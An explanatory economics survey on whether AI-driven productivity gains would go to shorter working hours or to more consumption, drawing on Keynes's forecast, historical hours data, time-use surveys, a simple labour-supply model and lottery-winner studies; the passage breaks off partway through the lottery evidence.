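# Would AI-driven productivity gains become leisure or more consumption?

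## What it means to take productivity gains as time or as goods

When an hour of work produces more than it used to, people can buy more, work less, or do some of each. Labour productivity, or productivity for short, is output per hour of work. It has risen greatly in industrial countries since the early nineteenth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) may raise it much further. Economists have long asked how people would use such gains.

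If a worker on a 40-hour week doubles her hourly output and her hourly pay doubles too, she can work the same hours for twice the income, earn her old income in 20 hours, or choose something in between, such as 30 hours for 50% more income. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, gives a more extreme example, in which a New Yorker's wage rises from $15 to $90 an hour. A 40-hour week then brings in $3,600 instead of $600, and the old $600 takes 6 hours and 40 minutes to earn. Few employees can choose their hours this freely, as CORE Econ points out. Over longer periods, though, people can move to jobs with longer or shorter hours, and voters can support laws that cap the working week.

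For a whole country the choice shows up in an accounting identity, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses to break down the growth of gross domestic product (GDP) per head:

output per person = productivity × hours worked per person

By definition, output per person equals productivity (output per hour) times hours worked per person. If productivity doubles and hours per person stay the same, output per person doubles. If hours fall by half, output per person doesn't change, and if they fall by a quarter, it rises by 50%. For small yearly changes, the percentages roughly add, so 2% productivity growth with a 0.5% fall in hours raises output per person by about 1.5%.

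According to the OECD, US output per hour rose from $50.8 in 1995 to $84.1 in 2024 at constant prices. Americans in 2024 could therefore have produced their 1995 output per person in about 60% of the hours. This arithmetic doesn't show whether they should have. Hours can also rise. In 2024, extra labour, rather than higher productivity, was the main source of GDP growth in 18 of the 21 countries with OECD figures.

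Output also slightly overstates the goods people get, because some of it only replaces worn-out equipment. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts this share at just under 10% of American GDP in 1929 and just under 16% in 2013.

### Keynes's forecast

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous prediction about this choice in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" a century later would be "between four and eight times as high as it is to-day", and he imagined a fifteen-hour working week. In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) converts that to 780 hours a year, compared with an average of 2,417 in Britain in 1931. Keynes's growth prediction has been about right so far, but people still work far more hours than he imagined.

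Keynes based his case for growth on compounding. Capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies roughly seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency in Europe was also rising by more than 1% a year. His forecast required only moderate growth, about 1.4% a year for a fourfold rise over a hundred years and about 2.1% for an eightfold rise. He made the forecast on the condition that there be no important wars and no important increase in population.

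Keynes's argument that wealth would lead to leisure also depended on a claim about wants. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may have no limit, but he thought absolute needs could be met fairly soon and that people would then prefer to give their energies to "non-economic purposes".

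Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week to meet people's desire for work, not as an estimate of how much work a rich society would require. He dreaded what would happen to people "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy" once they no longer needed to strive, and he expected that for a long time almost everyone would want some work in order to be content. He therefore proposed sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, and guessed that three hours a day would be enough for most people. Friedman links the short week to Keynes's remark that "a quarter of the human effort" might suffice, but that remark concerns only farming, mining and manufacturing, and Keynes expected it to come true within his own lifetime.

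The two halves of Keynes's forecast also don't fit together easily. Crafts's figure for 1931 works out at 46.5 hours a week. If the share of people with jobs stays the same, productivity has to rise about 25-fold, or 3.3% a year for a century, for output per person to rise eightfold while the week shrinks to 15 hours. Even a fourfold rise in output needs a 12-fold rise in productivity. Keynes did not do this calculation. Perhaps by "better off" he meant what people could afford if they went on working full hours. In that case, productivity rises eightfold, the fifteen-hour week uses up much of the gain, and people end up with about 2.6 times the goods of 1930. His wording allows either reading, and they differ a lot in how much of the gain people give up for time.

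### Why higher pay can shorten or lengthen the week

A rise in hourly pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. Through the income effect, people work less because being richer makes them want more of most things, including time off. Through the substitution effect, they work more because each hour off costs them more in lost pay. If the New Yorker's pay rises from $15 to $90 an hour, she can afford many more free afternoons, but a four-hour afternoon off costs her $360 in lost pay instead of $60.

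Whether the income effect or the substitution effect is larger depends on what people want, and in CORE Econ's model hours can rise or fall. Income that does not depend on hours worked, such as a gift or a dividend, has only the income effect, because it does not change how much pay a person gives up by taking an hour off. Keynes's forecast requires the income effect to be much larger than the substitution effect. Crafts lists other economists' explanations for why the forecast was wrong, including that the income effect was smaller and the substitution effect larger than Keynes had implicitly assumed.

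### Which hours count as leisure

If leisure means time not spent on paid work, unpaid household work, personal care or study, an hour less of paid work does not always add an hour of leisure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in personal care activities averaged 9.8 hours per day* (2026) gives American averages for 2025, covering everyone aged 15 and over and all seven days of the week.

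| Hours per day, 2025 | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and work-related activities | 3.32 | 3.82 | 2.84 |
| Household activities | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Personal care, including sleep | 9.80 | 9.59 | 10.00 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.76 |

Women did about an hour less paid work a day than men but had about 50 minutes less leisure, partly because they did more housework and family care. Calculating leisure by subtracting paid hours from the day would wrongly show women with more leisure than men. Crafts counts leisure and unpaid work together, so his figures measure time free from paid work. He notes that Keynes was plainly thinking about men's jobs.

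The averages for paid work look low because they include weekends, students and pensioners. Full-time workers averaged 8.1 hours on the days they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Hours per adult and hours per worker can also change by different amounts, and retirement is the main example. If people keep a 40-hour week but retire five years earlier, hours per adult fall while hours per worker hardly change. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect more time free of paid work than one in 1931, and that about two-thirds of the extra time would come after he retired.

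Unemployment also lowers hours per adult. A time diary may record a jobless person's afternoon as leisure, even though they would rather have spent it earning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' category "not employed" likewise combines people looking for work with those who have left the labour force, such as contented pensioners. Keynes expected some "technological unemployment" on the way to abundance, as people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary.

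People also take time off without leaving work. Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh (2016), in *Not Working at Work*, used American time diaries from 2003 to 2012 and found that employees spent about 34 minutes of a workplace day not working, roughly half of it eating. A third of them reported no such time. This on-the-job leisure hardly shows in official figures. The standard measure of hours worked, set out in the OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels*, excludes public holidays, paid leave and sick leave but includes idle time at work. If software cuts a day's tasks from eight hours to six and the worker idles for the other two, recorded hours, recorded output and measured productivity all stay the same. There are signs that this already happens on a small scale. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), AI use raised on-the-job leisure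 by 1.3 percentage points of users' working time, or about six minutes in an eight-hour day.

### A three-day week and 40% unemployment

In *AI, Unemployment and Work*, a Marginal Revolution blog post from April 2026, the economist Alex Tabarrok asked readers to imagine that AI would bring 40% unemployment, and then that it would bring a three-day week. The first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful, yet the total hours worked are about the same. Hours per person equal the share of people with jobs multiplied by hours per worker, so a 40% fall in employment has the same effect on the total as cutting everyone's week from five days to three.

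Tabarrok concludes that the difference is in distribution, and suggests an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays. The comparison is arithmetically sound, and it helps correct the habit of treating any fall in the demand for labour as a disaster. But we can't tell from total hours who ends up with the income. Suppose 100 people each earn $1,000 for a five-day week. Productivity then rises by two-thirds, so 60% of the hours produce the same output.

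| Who works | Hourly pay | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, three days each | Up by two-thirds | $1,000 each |
| All 100, three days each | Unchanged | $600 each |
| 60 people, five days each | Up by two-thirds | $1,667 each for 60, nothing for 40 |
| 60 people, five days each | Unchanged | $1,000 each for 60, nothing for 40 |

Hours and output are identical in all four rows. Where hourly pay stays flat, $40,000 a week that used to go to workers goes to the owners of the business. An extra holiday spreads the time off among workers, but they share in the money only if employers pay for the holiday. Friedman thinks Keynes went wrong on a similar question of distribution, because he forecast average living standards without allowing for changes in how countries divide income.

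The comparison also doesn't show whether workers chose the time off. A three-day week benefits someone who asked for it but leaves someone who wanted five days underemployed. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, Tabarrok mentions gentler ways to work less, such as longer retirement, longer childhood and more holidays. Managers in the same article would use the time differently. Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, describes cutting an eight-hour job to two hours and using the difference to get more work done. These are only a handful of executives, so their accounts show only that workers do not automatically get the time AI saves.

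### AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them

The argument so far assumes that employers still want human labour, which fits AI that makes workers more productive. Each hour of work produces more, pay may rise with it, and both the income effect and the substitution effect apply, as they did with electricity or the tractor. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) finds "early, tentative signals" of such gains in the official data. The forecasts it cites for the next decade run from 0.12 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year in the United States, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 1.3 points at the top of the range for the G7 economies. Even the highest figure would raise productivity by only about 14% over ten years. Taken entirely as time, that gain would cut a 40-hour week to about 35 hours, while Acemoglu's figure would cut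 it by about half an hour. Both forecasts date from 2024 or 2025, before the most capable current systems existed, and may well be too low.

Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work, so that output no longer depends mainly on human labour. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a move from an economy limited by human intelligence to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. The identity still holds there but is no longer informative, because if machines produce nearly everything and people work very little, output divided by human hours becomes enormous without an hour of anyone's work being worth more to an employer.

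*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models such an economy, in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, tends towards zero. People could still earn a wage, perhaps a decent one, but almost all income would go to the owners of the computers. The worker at the start can choose how many of her 40 hours to keep because her hours are worth buying. If they no longer are, she will have the time off whether she wants it or not, and the goods she can afford will depend on what she owns and what the government pays her.

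## How much of past growth was taken as time off

As long as employers have wanted human labour, people have taken most of the gain from higher productivity as goods and a smaller part as time off. Estimates of the share taken as time off range from zero to more than a third. Much of the disagreement comes from whose hours researchers count and how they calculate that share from two growth rates.

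*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record, with estimates of hours and output for the whole world from 1800 to 2025. An hour of work produced about €0.70 in 1800 and about €16 in 2025, after subtracting the wear on equipment, in 2025 euros adjusted for price differences between countries. Over the same period, the average worker's year fell from about 3,200 hours, which is 60 to 65 hours a week with no holidays, to about 2,100. The share of working-age people with jobs stayed near 60–65%, so hours per working-age person fell by a similar proportion, from about 2,100 a year to 1,300. These hours include unpaid work on family farms, which national accounts treat as production, but not housework.

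### Two ways to divide a 24-fold gain

Productivity rose about 24-fold while hours per person fell by about 38%, so output per person rose about 15-fold (24 × 0.62 ≈ 15).

Andreescu and colleagues answer 35–40%. They compare actual output with what people could have produced if they had kept to the hours of 1800. Output per person could have risen 24-fold and instead rose 15-fold, so people gave up 37.5% of what they could have had. On this method the share is simply the percentage fall in hours. (A breakdown by period in the same paper gives 33% for the two centuries, apparently because of rounding: if output rose 16-fold, people gave up a third.)

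The alternative is to compare growth rates. In a typical year productivity grew by about 1.4%, output per person grew by about 1.2%, and hours fell by about 0.2%. So roughly 15% of each year's growth went to time off. Logarithms give the same answer for the whole period at once, because they turn the multiplication into a sum:

ln 24 = ln 15 + ln 1.6

3.18 = 2.71 + 0.47

The 0.47 that went to shorter hours is 15% of 3.18.

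Both calculations are correct and describe the same history, but the share in the first rises as growth continues, even if people never change their habits. A society that always puts 15% of its growth into time off gives up 10% of its potential output by the time productivity has doubled, 38% after a 24-fold rise and half after a 100-fold rise. The logarithmic share stays at 15% throughout, so it is better for comparing periods of different lengths. All shares of growth from here on are logarithmic.

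The share of growth taken as time off follows from the hours elasticity, the percentage change in hours that goes with a 1% rise in productivity. An elasticity of −0.15 means that 15% of growth goes to time off. Andreescu and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about −0.15 across all their countries and years, ranging from −0.13 to −0.19 depending on the specification.

Andreescu and colleagues' breakdown implies that world hours per person rose by about 4% between 1800 and 1860, fell by 41% between 1860 and 1980, and have risen by about 8% since. Judging by the productivity growth they report for overlapping periods, about 25–30% of growth went to time off from 1860 to 1980, when, they stress, the labour movement was strongest. Since 1980, no growth has gone to time off for the world as a whole. Within countries, hours have still tended to fall as productivity rises, but more weakly, with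 an elasticity of −0.08 per worker and −0.12 per working-age person. Andreescu and colleagues attribute the recent levelling-off to women's rising employment. Faster population growth in regions with long working weeks may also have contributed.

The early figures are the weakest part of this record. For the years before 1960, Andreescu and colleagues rely mostly on surveys of manufacturing, which they defend by showing that since then, factory workers' weeks have usually been within an hour or two of other workers'. The gap was wider in the United States in 1900. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) puts the manufacturing week at 53 to 59 hours, compared with 46 for farm workers and 36 for government employees. About two-thirds of the world's workers farmed in 1800. If their weeks were also shorter than those in factories, hours fell by less than 38%, and people took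 less than 15% of growth as time off.

### The decline since 1870 and the American exception

The evidence is somewhat firmer for richer countries. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) covers 25 countries, most of them rich, and finds that yearly hours per person fell by 0.46% a year between 1870 and 1998, and by 0.40% a year between 1950 and 1998. At those rates hours take roughly 150 to 175 years to halve, so the decline is easy to miss in a decade or two of data. If productivity grows by 2.5% a year, the paper's illustrative rate, a 0.46% fall in hours means that about 18% of growth goes to time off. That is close to the worldwide figure, although the two estimates share some difficulties. The first data points in the 25-country series are extrapolations for every country except Britain.

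In the United States, by contrast, hours per person aged 15 to 64 showed no trend between 1950 and 2013, and many economists treated this as the normal case when they built models of the whole economy. Boppart and Krusell argue that it is an exception, shared mainly with Canada. Hours per American worker outside farming fell by about 0.3% a year from 1830 to 2015, and by about 0.2% a year after 1970. Hours per person stayed flat only because a growing share of Americans took jobs. Boppart and Krusell reasoned that hours per person would fall again if that share stopped growing.

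In *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026) find that about half of the 1990s gap in hours worked between Americans and people in other countries has since closed. American hours per person fell after 2000, while people in the other countries began to work more. They attribute the American decline mainly to public health benefits for people without jobs, so it may not be a case of growth taken as time off. Because hours rose in the other countries, the recent data are hard to read as a single steady decline.

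### Workers, adults and people in their prime

How much American working hours have fallen depends heavily on who is included in the average. In Ramey and Francis's figures, the average worker put in 53 hours a week in 1900 and just under 38 in 2005, a fall of more than 15 hours. But the share of people aged 14 and over in the labour force rose from 55% to 64%. Multiplying hours per worker by that share gives about 29 hours per person aged 14 and over in 1900 and about 24 in 2005, a fall of only five hours. Among people aged 25 to 54, whom Ramey and Francis define as being of prime working age, hours per person did not fall at all.

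| United States, 1900–2005 | Change in weekly hours | Share of growth taken as time |
|---|---|---|
| Per worker | 53 to just under 38 | About 17% |
| Per person aged 14 and over | About 29 to 24 | About 10% |
| Per person aged 25–54 | Essentially none | About 0% |

The shares in the last column are rough and assume productivity growth of about 1.9% a year, in line with the estimates by Andreescu and colleagues for North America and Oceania. The three rows would still differ under any plausible growth rate. All three describe the same country over the same century, yet a writer could honestly conclude that Keynes was partly right or completely wrong, depending on which row they used.

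The five-hour fall per person came entirely from the young and the old. Americans aged 14 to 24 worked much less in 2005 than in 1900, but nearly all of that time went into school rather than leisure. Older people stopped working at a younger age. Among those aged 25 to 54, women's paid hours rose by as much as men's fell.

*How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) finds the same offsetting shift in much of the world. It uses the database introduced in their *Global Working Hours* (2025), which draws on labour force surveys from 160 countries with 97% of the world's population. Some 59% of adults have jobs and work an average of 43 hours a week, so the average across all adults is about 25. Among people aged 20 to 59, total hours hardly change as countries grow richer. Men's hours fall, mainly because employed men work shorter weeks, and women's rise because more women take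 jobs. In many countries the two changes cancel out exactly. American adults of these ages averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and still do today.

Teenagers and older people do work less in richer countries, but Gethin and Saez trace this to school attendance and public pensions. Once they take these into account, national income no longer predicts hours at those ages. They conclude that the idea that people work less as the world grows richer is "entirely wrong".

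That seems too strong. It fairly describes the total for prime-age adults, the group most people have in mind when they imagine a shorter week, but it fits employed men less well, because their weeks did shorten. Schooling and pensions are also expensive, and a country has to be fairly rich before most of its 17-year-olds can study and most of its 70-year-olds can stop earning. Growth may well lie behind both, even if governments decide how to use it. The study's summary of its own data isn't entirely settled either. Its first abstract described hours per adult as slightly bell-shaped, rising and then falling with national income, while Gethin's later abstract of *Global Working Hours* describes them as slightly declining.

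### Comparisons between countries and between earners

*How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) compares rich and poor countries at one date, whereas most of the evidence so far has followed countries over time. It uses household surveys, mostly from around 2005. Adults in the poorest third of countries worked 28.5 hours a week on average, compared with 22.2 in the middle third and 18.9 in the richest. The implied elasticity is −0.15, the same as the two-century estimate.

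The match is less reassuring than it looks, because hours fall in different ways in the two comparisons. In the world series since 1800, the share of people with jobs barely changed, and almost all of the fall came from workers working fewer hours a year. Bick and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the difference between poor and rich countries today to the share of adults with jobs, which is 75% in the poorest countries and 55% in the richest. Workers in middle-income countries have the longest weeks, at 41 hours, compared with 38 in poor countries and 35 in rich ones.

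Estimates for poor countries also vary between studies. *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Gethin and Saez's research, gives 23 hours per adult in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The figure for rich countries is close to Bick and colleagues', but the one for poor countries is more than five hours lower. Bick and colleagues restricted their main comparison to 48 countries whose surveys covered the whole year and asked about hours in the same way, and only 11 of those were poor. When they added 32 countries with less comparable surveys, their average for poor countries dropped to 26.9. Whether people in the poorest countries appear to work the most therefore depends partly on how a study balances data quality against wide coverage.

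Within most poor and middle-income countries, workers with higher hourly pay work fewer hours. Within the richest countries, they work about the same hours or more. Bick and colleagues estimate that an American man who earns 10% more per hour than another man of the same age works about 0.9% longer, and an American woman about 1.2% longer. Earlier work by the economist Dora Costa, which they cite, found that better-paid Americans worked shorter hours in the 1890s, but that better-paid women worked longer hours by 1973 and better-paid men by 1991.

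The reversal comes from comparing people with different jobs, skills and ambitions at one moment, and it leaves out everyone without a job, so it doesn't show that rising pay now makes rich countries work more. Surgeons may work longer than cashiers every year even as both work less than they did a generation ago. The reversal does show who has the free time. Keynes expected leisure to be a problem first for the well-off, but in today's rich countries the best-paid workers tend to have the longest weeks.

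### Where the free time came from

Americans gained leisure between 1965 and 2003, even though average paid hours per working-age adult stayed about level. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) linked five time-diary surveys and found that leisure rose by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women, depending on the definition. Their preferred estimates in an earlier working paper, adjusted for changes in the make-up of the population, were 7.9 hours for men and 6.0 for women. Men gained the time by doing less paid work. Women did about 5 hours more paid work a week but about 11 hours less housework and other home production.

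The time-use surveys that Andreescu and colleagues collected suggest the same for Europe. The table gives average weekly hours for people aged 15 to 64, with or without jobs. The last column is the simple average of men's and women's total work.

| | Women, paid | Women, household | Men, paid | Men, household | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1960–1980 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 12.9 | 53.1 |
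| Europe, 2000–2025 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
| North America and Oceania, 1960–1980 | 16.5 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 14.2 | 52.5 |
| North America and Oceania, 2000–2025 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 16.9 | 49.1 |

Averaged over both sexes, paid work stayed at about 24 hours a week in Europe and about 26 in North America and Oceania. Total work still fell, by nearly six hours in Europe and three and a half in North America and Oceania, because women cut their household work by far more than men increased theirs. The early European numbers come from only a few surveys, so the size of the fall there is uncertain. But it is fairly clear that the average adult's extra free time over the past half-century came from doing less household work.

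Growth does not divide neatly into goods and time, because some goods save time. A microwave or a takeaway meal counts as consumption, but either can save someone an hour of cooking. Aguiar and Hurst think the long decline in household work means that people can easily replace their own time with purchases, that household technology has kept improving, or both. Bick and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. In the smaller group of surveys where they could measure cooking, cleaning, child care, shopping and fetching water and firewood, adults spent about 25 hours a week on these tasks in poor and middle-income countries and about 18 in rich ones.

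Ramey and Francis find much smaller gains in leisure. They calculate that household work per American aged 14 and over fell by only half an hour a week between 1900 and 2005, because men and retired people took on more of it. Leisure rose by about four hours a week over the century. For people aged 25 to 54, it rose by five hours up to 1980 and then fell back to its 1900 level, while people over 65 gained 14 hours.

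These results differ from Aguiar and Hurst's partly because of the starting year, since women did a lot of household work in 1965. Aguiar and Hurst also noted that an earlier version of Ramey and Francis's work averaged over children as well as adults. Children have a lot of free time and their share of the population has shrunk, so including them hides part of the rise in adult leisure. But including children can't explain the disagreement over people aged 25 to 54, and it remains unclear whether mid-life Americans gained any leisure after 1980.

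More recent diaries suggest that the gender shift is continuing, though unevenly. *Gender Convergence in Couples' Time Use Following the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) uses the American Time Use Survey to show that prime-age men's and women's weekly work hours moved in parallel from 2011 to 2019 and then abruptly converged in the years after the pandemic.

### Counting over a lifetime

Weekly averages also miss how free time has changed over a whole lifetime. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man could expect about 173,000 waking hours free of paid work over the rest of his life in 1931 and about 277,000 in 2011, an increase of 60%. Paid work's share of his expected waking hours fell from 37% to 20%, and his expected retirement lengthened from under 5 years to more than 16. His free time before retirement rose by only 24%, and almost half of that gain came from holidays, which grew from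 about two weeks a year to nearly six.

Keynes never forecast free time over a whole lifetime, so Crafts constructed a forecast for him, assuming a 15-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts in the 1930s thought possible. Under these assumptions, lifetime free time would rise by about 51%. British men have already gained more than that.

Crafts tests an objection from Robert and Edward Skidelsky that people may be less able to enjoy leisure at the end of their lives, when their health is failing. He counts each hour in retirement as half an hour, which cuts the increase since 1931 from 60% to 44%. That is below the forecast he made for Keynes assuming retirement at 65, but roughly equal to a version assuming retirement at 60. He doubts that such a steep discount is right. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015, people aged 65 to 85 rated their satisfaction with life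 at 7.7 to 7.85 out of 10, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. This is decent evidence that retirement is pleasant on average, but it doesn't show whether people would have preferred some of that time off at 35, with small children at home.

A bigger problem for the comparison with Keynes is that much of the extra time comes from living longer, and men did not give up goods to get it the way someone gives up pay for a shorter week. By Crafts's figures, if British men had adopted the working hours and retirement habits of 2011 but kept the life expectancy of 1931, their lifetime free hours would have risen by about 22% instead of 60%. Ramey and Francis find that lifetime leisure in the United States rose by almost 50% over the twentieth century, and that virtually all of the increase came from extra years of life.

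Longer retirements may even have kept the working week from shrinking, because people have to pay for them. Crafts gives the example of someone with a final-salary pension who goes half-time at 55. The lost earnings and pension would add up to nearly 9 years of full pay at 1931 life expectancy and 11 years at 2011 life expectancy.

### How far growth became consumption

The claim is mostly right about output. About 85% of the world's productivity growth since 1800 went into producing more, and for American adults in the twentieth century the share was closer to 90%. Consumers got most of that output, at least in Britain. According to Crafts's figures, consumption per person there rose 4.7-fold between 1931 and 2011, while GDP per person rose 5.2-fold.

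The claim is strongest for prime-age adults as a whole and for the world since 1980. It is weakest for employed men in rich countries, who took a substantial part of the gain as shorter weeks and longer holidays between the late nineteenth century and the late twentieth. It is also misleading for women, many of whom exchanged unpaid work for paid work and gained somewhat more free time as well as more income. If the remaining 15% were taken as time off, a doubling of productivity would shorten a 40-hour week to about 36 hours and raise output per person by 80%. At the weaker per-worker rate seen since 1980, the week would still be almost 38 hours.

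## Why higher pay and unearned income affect hours differently

Over the past two centuries, most people grew richer because their hourly pay rose. The income effect, which reduces hours, only slightly outweighed the substitution effect, which increases them. Unearned income has no substitution effect to offset the income effect. AI could raise either pay or unearned income. Historically, people took 15% of growth as time off, but that figure is a reasonable guide only if the gains keep coming through pay.

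### A worker who chooses her own hours

A small model makes the difference exact. A worker chooses how many hours to work, h, and how much to consume, c. A utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to combinations she likes better, describes what she wants:

utility = ln c − h²/2

Because of the logarithm, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her once her consumption has doubled. The term h²/2 is the burden of work, and each extra hour is harder to bear than the one before. She spends everything she receives, so her budget is

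c = wh + T

where w is her hourly pay and T is her unearned income, such as a dividend or a benefit.

She keeps adding hours until one more is no longer worth it. An extra hour brings in w dollars, each worth 1/c to her, and adds h to her burden. At her best choice the two are equal:

w/c = h

Putting the budget in place of c and rearranging gives

wh² + Th − w = 0

If she has no unearned income, T is zero, the pay terms cancel, and h = 1 whatever her pay. Let h = 1 stand for a 40-hour week, and let her pay start at w = 1, so she earns 1. When her pay doubles, she still works 40 hours and consumes twice as much.

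Her hours stay the same because two large effects offset each other. Suppose her hourly pay doubled, but a fixed tax, the same however long she worked, left her no better off than before. The tax would be about 1.2 times her old earnings. She would work nearly 54 hours because each hour now earned double, and this increase from 40 hours is the substitution effect. If the government refunded the tax, the income effect would bring her back to 40.

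If her pay instead stays at 1 and she receives an unearned dividend of 1, as much as she used to earn, the equation becomes h² + h − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. She works about 25 hours and consumes 1.62. At 40 hours, either the pay rise or the dividend would have doubled her income. She takes none of the pay rise as time off, but with the dividend she works less and gives up earnings equal to 38% of it.

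In this model, hours depend only on the ratio of unearned income to pay, T/w. If both grow tenfold, her hours don't change. If she already has the dividend and her pay then doubles, her hours go back up from 25 a week to 31. If the dividend grows to ten times what a full week of work would earn, she works four hours a week.

How much a dividend cuts her hours depends on how steeply the burden of work rises, which we can't learn from how people respond to pay. If we replace h²/2 with h¹⁰/10, the burden climbs much faster around 40 hours. Doubling her pay still leaves her at 40 hours, but the dividend now cuts her week only to about 37. Two countries could therefore have identical histories of pay and hours but respond very differently to the same dividend.

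### Projecting a steady decline

Real workers did take some of their higher pay as time off, so the logarithm can't be quite right. Boppart and Krusell worked out which preferences would make hours fall at a constant rate while productivity grows at a constant rate. If productivity rises by a factor γ, and pay rises with it, then for people with these preferences

hours change by the factor γ^(−ν)

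consumption changes by the factor γ^(1−ν)

The parameter ν (nu) is the hours elasticity with its sign reversed. Hours stay constant when ν is zero and fall when it is positive, because the income effect then outweighs the substitution effect.

Replacing ln c with −2/√c gives the worker in the model such preferences. An extra dollar then loses value faster as she gets richer. When her consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth about 35% of what it was, instead of half. Without unearned income, her best choice of hours becomes h = w^(−0.2), so ν is 0.2, and doubling her pay shortens her week from 40 hours to about 35.

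Boppart and Krusell also estimate ν at about 0.2, using rough averages of 2% annual productivity growth and a 0.4% annual fall in hours. The worldwide estimate since 1800 is about 0.15, and the estimate for workers within countries since 1980 is 0.08. The table applies all three to a 40-hour week.

| ν | Week after a tenfold rise in productivity | Week after a hundredfold rise | Rise needed for a 15-hour week |
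|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 33 hours | 28 hours | Over 200,000-fold |
| 0.15 | 28 hours | 20 hours | About 700-fold |
| 0.20 | 25 hours | 16 hours | About 135-fold |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. With ν at 0.15, a hundredfold rise in productivity halves working hours and multiplies consumption by 50. If productivity grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 250 years to rise 135-fold and about 330 to rise 700-fold. At 10% a year, it would take about 50 and 70 years. Small errors in ν matter a great deal, since raising it from 0.15 to 0.2 cuts the productivity rise needed for Keynes's week from 700-fold to 135-fold.

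We have three reasons to distrust the extrapolation. Boppart and Krusell assumed a constant rate of decline and then looked for preferences to match it, so their result isn't evidence that ν will stay constant as people become far richer. A further hundredfold rise in productivity would take us well beyond the historical record. And the historical estimates combine what people wanted with the effects of labour laws, schooling and pensions, so a change in any of these could change ν.

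In the formula, hours keep falling but never reach zero. But Boppart and Krusell think it reasonable that people with enough wealth relative to their pay would choose not to work at all. Average hours might then fall because some people stop working while others keep working a full week.

The table also depends on how people receive the productivity gains. If AI raises unearned income faster than pay, hours should fall faster than the table shows. If the gains never raise pay, a worker with no other income has no reason to change her hours. *Artificial intelligence and the 'age of leisure'* (2026), a blog post written for an economics class, makes its whole argument conditional on higher wages. It notes that without them, people may still have more free time, but because demand for their labour is weaker rather than by choice.

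Assumptions about the income effect can even determine whether a forecast shows hours rising or falling. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) simulates an AI advance that makes computing 50% more efficient and new business projects easier to start. After 15 years, the same advance leaves paid hours 2.31% higher with no income effect, 0.27% higher in the main case, which has a partial one, and 0.57% lower with logarithmic utility from consumption. Hours fall in the logarithmic case, unlike those of the worker above, because the households also own the firms, so their consumption rises by more than their wages.

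The main case is hard to reconcile with history. For someone with those preferences and no unearned income, a 1% rise in pay lengthens hours by about 0.15%. At that rate, the 24-fold rise in productivity since 1800 would have lengthened working time by about 60%, but working time fell by more than a third. Esposito and Zhang defend their choice with evidence from lottery winners, but a prize does not raise hourly pay, so that evidence covers only the income effect.

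### What lottery winners do

Lotteries offer a good test of the income effect, because chance decides who becomes richer.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) used official registers to track the earnings of about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. It compared players who had the same chance of a large prize, such as savers who won the same number of prizes in the same monthly draw, so that only luck decided who won more.

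Lottery winners reduced their earnings almost at once, by about 1.1% of the prize each year, and the effect lasted at least ten years. A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, lowered yearly earnings by 5.5%, shortened the working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%, and reduced the share of winners with jobs by about two percentage points. Most of the fall in earnings came from shorter hours, and winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

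Lottery winners reduce their earnings modestly relative to the size of the prize. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that winning 1 million kronor raised the average winner's lifetime resources by about 21% but lowered after-tax labour income by only 3.6%. They use a model to extend the results over a whole working life, and estimate that a 20-year-old gives up about 17 kronor of earnings for every 100 kronor won, and a 60-year-old about 4.

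American winners respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records for 1999 to 2016 to study 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. It compared winners with people who won in later years. Winners' wages fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11%.

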